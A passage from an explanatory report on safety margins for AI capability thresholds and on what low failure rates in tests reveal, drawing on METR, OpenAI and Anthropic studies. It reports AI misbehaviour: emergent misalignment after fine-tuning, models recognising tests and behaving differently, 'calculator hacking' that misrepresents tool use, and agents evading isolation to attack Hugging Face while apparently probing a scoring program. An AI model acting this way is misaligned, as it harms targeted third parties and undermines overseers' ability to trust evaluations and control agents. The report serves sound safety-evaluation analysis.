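Whether a margin can cover later improvements depends partly on whether the gains level off. Suppose a model's horizon starts at 2 hours and rises to 3, 3.5 and 3.75 hours as testers double its computing budget three times. Each gain is half the previous one. If that pattern continues, the horizon will never exceed 4 hours, so a margin of twice the first measurement is enough.

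If the testers instead get 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 hours, each doubling of the budget multiplies the horizon by 1.5, with no sign of a limit. A user with about 11 times the original budget would use up a fourfold margin, and a user with a larger budget could exceed it. No fixed margin covers this kind of improvement unless something else limits the budget.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can impose such a limit, watch for new scaffolds and repeat its tests when users find better ones. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can train the model further and run it for as long as they can afford. Even when gains have levelled off, the company has learned only about the methods it has tried. Running the same scaffold more often narrows the sampling interval but doesn't show what a better scaffold could do, just as extra tests on short rods did not show that a long one would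 buckle.

### How growth uses up a margin

AI companies also keep releasing better models. If the time horizon doubles every T months, a new model after t months has 2^(t/T) times the horizon of today's. It reaches a threshold m times today's horizon when 2^(t/T) equals m, so

lifetime of the margin = T × log₂(m)

A fourfold margin lasts for two doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's earlier chart, and METR's January update gives 89 days for the period since 2024.

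| Ratio of threshold to today's horizon | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 2 months | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 32 months | 18 months | 13 months |

Aircraft engineers' safety factor of 1.5 has lasted since the 1930s because aircraft loads do not double every few months. If an AI model's horizon were below a threshold by the same ratio, growth at the fastest rate would close the gap within seven weeks.

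Measurement error shortens the time further. If the true horizon is k times the measured one, only the ratio m/k remains, and the margin lasts T × log₂(m/k). For GPT-5.6 Sol, measured at 11.3 hours, a threshold four times higher is about 45 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the next models should reach it in eight months. But if the true horizon is already 40 hours, the upper end of METR's interval, they will reach it in about three weeks. The company cannot count on the same fourfold margin to cover both measurement error and eight months of growth.

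Growth also comes in jumps, because companies release one model at a time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. A four-month doubling time would have predicted a little under 8. That single release would have exceeded a twofold margin above Opus 4.5. Part of the jump may come from the few public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did so well, but a company has to plan for the largest step between two tests, which can be larger than the average trend predicts.

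The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. If METR's human times are all double what they should be, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the error cancels out in comparisons between models. The error would not cancel if METR had systematically used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

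The error also does not cancel if the company defines its threshold in terms of real work instead of METR's tasks. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long as those on AI companies' own work. If he is right, models could be much further from a dangerous level than METR's chart suggests. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 33 equals about 20 months of growth. Naam also reports slower growth on OpenAI's internal tasks than the forecasts predict, which would make a margin last even longer. This evidence gives some reason to think the benchmark figures err on the side of safety, but it comes from tasks companies give to their own models, which may not resemble the tasks an attacker would choose.

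### An argument that GPT-5.6 Sol was not dangerous

METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon reliably, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also did not believe that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, from which it inferred that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

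The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the best existing models are far enough from full automation that a slightly better one would fall short too. That was reasonable in June 2026, because the companies using the best models would probably have noticed if the models could already run AI research without people. The margin is the distance between those models and full automation, and METR does not say how large it is.

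Several things could go wrong that this margin does not clearly cover:

- OpenAI's benchmark scores could understate what the model can do with better tools or further training.
- The model could be a larger jump than the trend suggests, as Opus 4.6 was.
- Skills missing from the benchmarks could matter more for automating research than the skills in them.
- The model could have performed worse in the tests than it was able to.
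- AI research could become dangerously fast before anyone automates all of it.

METR reduced some of these risks because OpenAI gave it a version of the model without the usual safeguards, advice on setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, and access to the model's written reasoning. The results on judgement that METR published in November also support its conclusion, since a model that can't design a useful evaluation is probably not ready to run a research programme alone. But METR lost its most direct check on a sudden jump because the time horizon was unreliable. The trend in earlier models can't replace that check, because it predicts what a new model should be able to do but doesn't measure whether the model can do more.

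Readers also have to take some of the evidence on trust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information.

### When the threshold lies inside the interval

Anthropic soon had to deal in practice with the danger that AI might speed up research before fully automating it. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached this threshold and invited METR to check. The investigation took 11 weeks, and METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

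METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. One piece of evidence was an index of benchmark scores that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

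The threshold of 2 lies in the middle of both intervals, so we cannot tell from the measurement whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it probably has, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The answer may also depend on whether only AI's contribution counts. 80,000 Hours reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic gained one extra year of progress in a year and AI contributed 80 percent of it, the speed-up from AI alone would be 1.8, just below the threshold.

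Anthropic planned to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reached the threshold. A margin for measurement error would have required them earlier. The upper end of METR's range is 1.5 times the central estimate, so if later measurements are equally uncertain, the estimate has to stay below about 1.33 to keep the whole range below 2. Outsiders can't judge whether a factor of 1.5 is enough, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

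## What can a low failure rate in tests show about an AI system in use?

A developer can argue that a weak model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm. For a more capable model, the developer may argue instead that it almost never misbehaves, and point to thousands of tests in which it behaved well.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If p is the chance of failure in one test, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000. If p were higher, the developer would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The real rate could be zero, but if it is 3 in 10,000, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

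After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 100 million takes about 300 million tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Yet people use language models often enough for such probabilities to matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that answers a million queries a day. With a failure rate of 1 in a million, it would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

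As with the statistical testing of ordinary programs, the bound on the failure rate holds only if use resembles the tests. The model must also stay the same after testing, and the marking must catch every failure. If the marking misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

Repeating the same tests helps less than running new ones. A developer who asks 100 questions 100 times each and sees no failures has 10,000 results but has tested only 100 questions. If each question either always or never causes a failure, the results show only that fewer than about 3 in 100 questions cause one.

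A test that asks each question only once can miss harmful answers, because a model's answers vary randomly. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74 percent produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. Rewording a request could also change the risk. For another model, Phi-4, they estimated that one request had a 5 in a trillion chance of producing a harmful answer, while the most dangerous of 25 harmless-looking rewordings had a 1.5 in 1,000 chance.

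### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

A test that records only success or failure does not show how close each safe answer came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to forecast failures across many more queries than they tested. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

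They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the one engineers use for extreme snow loads. In that case,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, so they fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to rarer queries.

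Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same number, here two-thirds. The forecast for larger numbers of queries is then:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
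| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The developer might have seen 1,000 safe answers to 1,000 queries and would still have a warning.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries about each substance, then used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50.

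As with snow loads, the choice of distribution mattered. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a method that assumed normally distributed scores underestimated it 72 percent of the time. The Gumbel method also better predicted when different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute. This method misses the many other wordings in which a model can give the same harmful information.

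Angell and colleagues removed the shortcut by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two models. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20 percent of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's failure probability is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of this size from only 500 answers.

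They then used these estimates to test extreme-value forecasting on queries left out of the fitting, and the forecasts were accurate. But this was an easy test. They had randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two groups, so nearly every request had rewordings in both. The second group was also only slightly more than twice the size of the first, whereas a developer may need to extrapolate from thousands of queries to billions.

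*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also extrapolates along straight lines. Its error bands widen the further it extrapolates, but they do not account for a possible bend in the line.

### The comparison with a hundred-year flood

Engineers use similar statistics to estimate a hundred-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. With forty years of records, they can fit a curve to the yearly highest water levels and extend it past the worst flood on record. This can work because heavy rain causes both the recorded floods and the larger one they want to predict.

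The records contain no information about a dam that someone will build upstream next year and that will later burst. Similarly, Jones and colleagues can forecast a failure that their sample of queries nearly produced, but not one that begins when the model, its tools or its users change. They say that they did not study differences between test queries and real ones, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

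Even for a known behaviour, the estimated rate depends on which queries researchers choose. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. The results varied substantially with the method of generating the queries, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of how often this happens in real use.

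### When training on one task changes the rest

In emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as one would expect. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to coding about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. In one answer, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

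If a developer had put those questions to the original GPT-4o 10,000 times without a misaligned answer, the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 would have been correct for that model. The fine-tuned model's failure rate was more than 600 times that bound. Testing the fine-tuned model's code for security flaws would have revealed those flaws but not its misaligned answers to other questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon found a partial explanation, reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that became stronger after fine-tuning, and the most important one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models. The bad examples therefore seem to make the model take on a bad character, which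 affects its answers on other subjects.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns to web pages with stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues produced the effect with artificial examples of wrong advice about health, law and car repair. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct the model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

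### Models that can recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in tests because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often recognise tests, and warns that test results are not valid evidence if models then behave differently in use.

OpenAI measured how much tests can differ from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of its own tests and of its conversations with users, and asked it which were tests. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of the real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

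Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all 10,000 tests, only 100 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound.

This is a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. In 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in tests for misaligned behaviour, depending on the type of test, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. Those figures could be too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it.

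Williams and colleagues try to avoid the problem by testing new models on real conversations. They take a user's conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. The results on three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

They also checked their forecasts against later use. Across three releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

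The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

OpenAI says it has started using the method in its safety reviews before release. The method removes some obvious differences between tests and use, but a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million. Tests based on old conversations may also miss dangers from a new model's tools.

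### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

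Tests of one agent at a time would be poor evidence about such an event, because predicting it from them requires assuming that one agent's behaviour does not affect another's. Suppose such tests had shown that an agent joins an attack less than 3 times in 10,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 50,000 of them had acted independently, fewer than 15 would have joined on average. That calculation no longer applied once the agents could exchange messages.

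The attack also happened during an evaluation, before any decision to release the model, so a safety margin on that decision would not have prevented it.

### Would a larger margin have been enough?

A developer can put a margin on a failure rate by multiplying the measured upper bound by a safety factor and asking whether the result is still acceptable. With a factor of 10, for example, a bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000. The size of the factor needed depends on which assumption was wrong:

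| Case | Assumption that failed | Could a larger factor cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | The simulation matches real conditions | Yes, a factor above 21 |
| Emergent misalignment | Training on one task leaves other behaviour unchanged | Only a factor above 600 |
| Test recognition | The model behaves the same in tests and in use | Not if the model recognises every test |
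| The Hugging Face attack | Agents act independently | Perhaps for the number of agents, but not for what they did together |

The factor for calculator hacking is large but usable for minor misbehaviour. A factor of 600 would raise the bound from 3 in 10,000 to 18 percent, and a company that used it routinely could release almost nothing. The company would do better to retest the model after every round of training, including on subjects unrelated to that training.

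A factor of 50 would have raised the expected number of participating agents from 15 to 750, enough to cover the 700 that joined. But METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so counting them as 700 separate failures would miss part of the danger. Preventing the agents from communicating would have addressed that danger more directly, without anyone having to know what they would do.

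### Turning surprises into tests

Developers can answer that each surprise becomes a known risk, which they can then test for. This has already happened with emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides a benchmark for it, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from the training data whether it will occur. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona pattern sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's answers did.

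Similarly, launch risk halved about every 40 flights as rocket engineers found and removed causes of failure. AI researchers have an easier job in some respects, because they can repeat an experiment cheaply without destroying anything and can undo some faults quickly. For example, Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

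A new test for a failure does not remove its cause, and may not measure the failure well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that emergent misalignment is still hard to measure reliably, and that particular behaviours can change a lot even when the overall rate is low. Tests can also become less useful if models learn to recognise them. Rocket engineers don't have this problem, because a valve works the same whether or not it is being inspected.

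Finding the cause can be difficult too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Rocket engineers often kept flying much the same design after a failure, but an AI company may be preparing a new model by the time the investigation ends. A rocket also usually fails on one flight at a time, while people may use a faulty AI model millions of times before its developer finds the cause.

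Williams and colleagues provide some evidence about how often new kinds of failure appear. Across the GPT-5 models they studied, they know of only one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations, calculator hacking. They found no new kind when they checked real conversations with GPT-5.4, although that check could only be expected to detect behaviours that occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. This is encouraging for ordinary chat, but the data excluded business accounts, coding agents and customers who connect their own software to the models. Companies would need to publish similar counts for agents for each release before anyone could tell whether surprises like the Hugging Face attack are becoming rarer.
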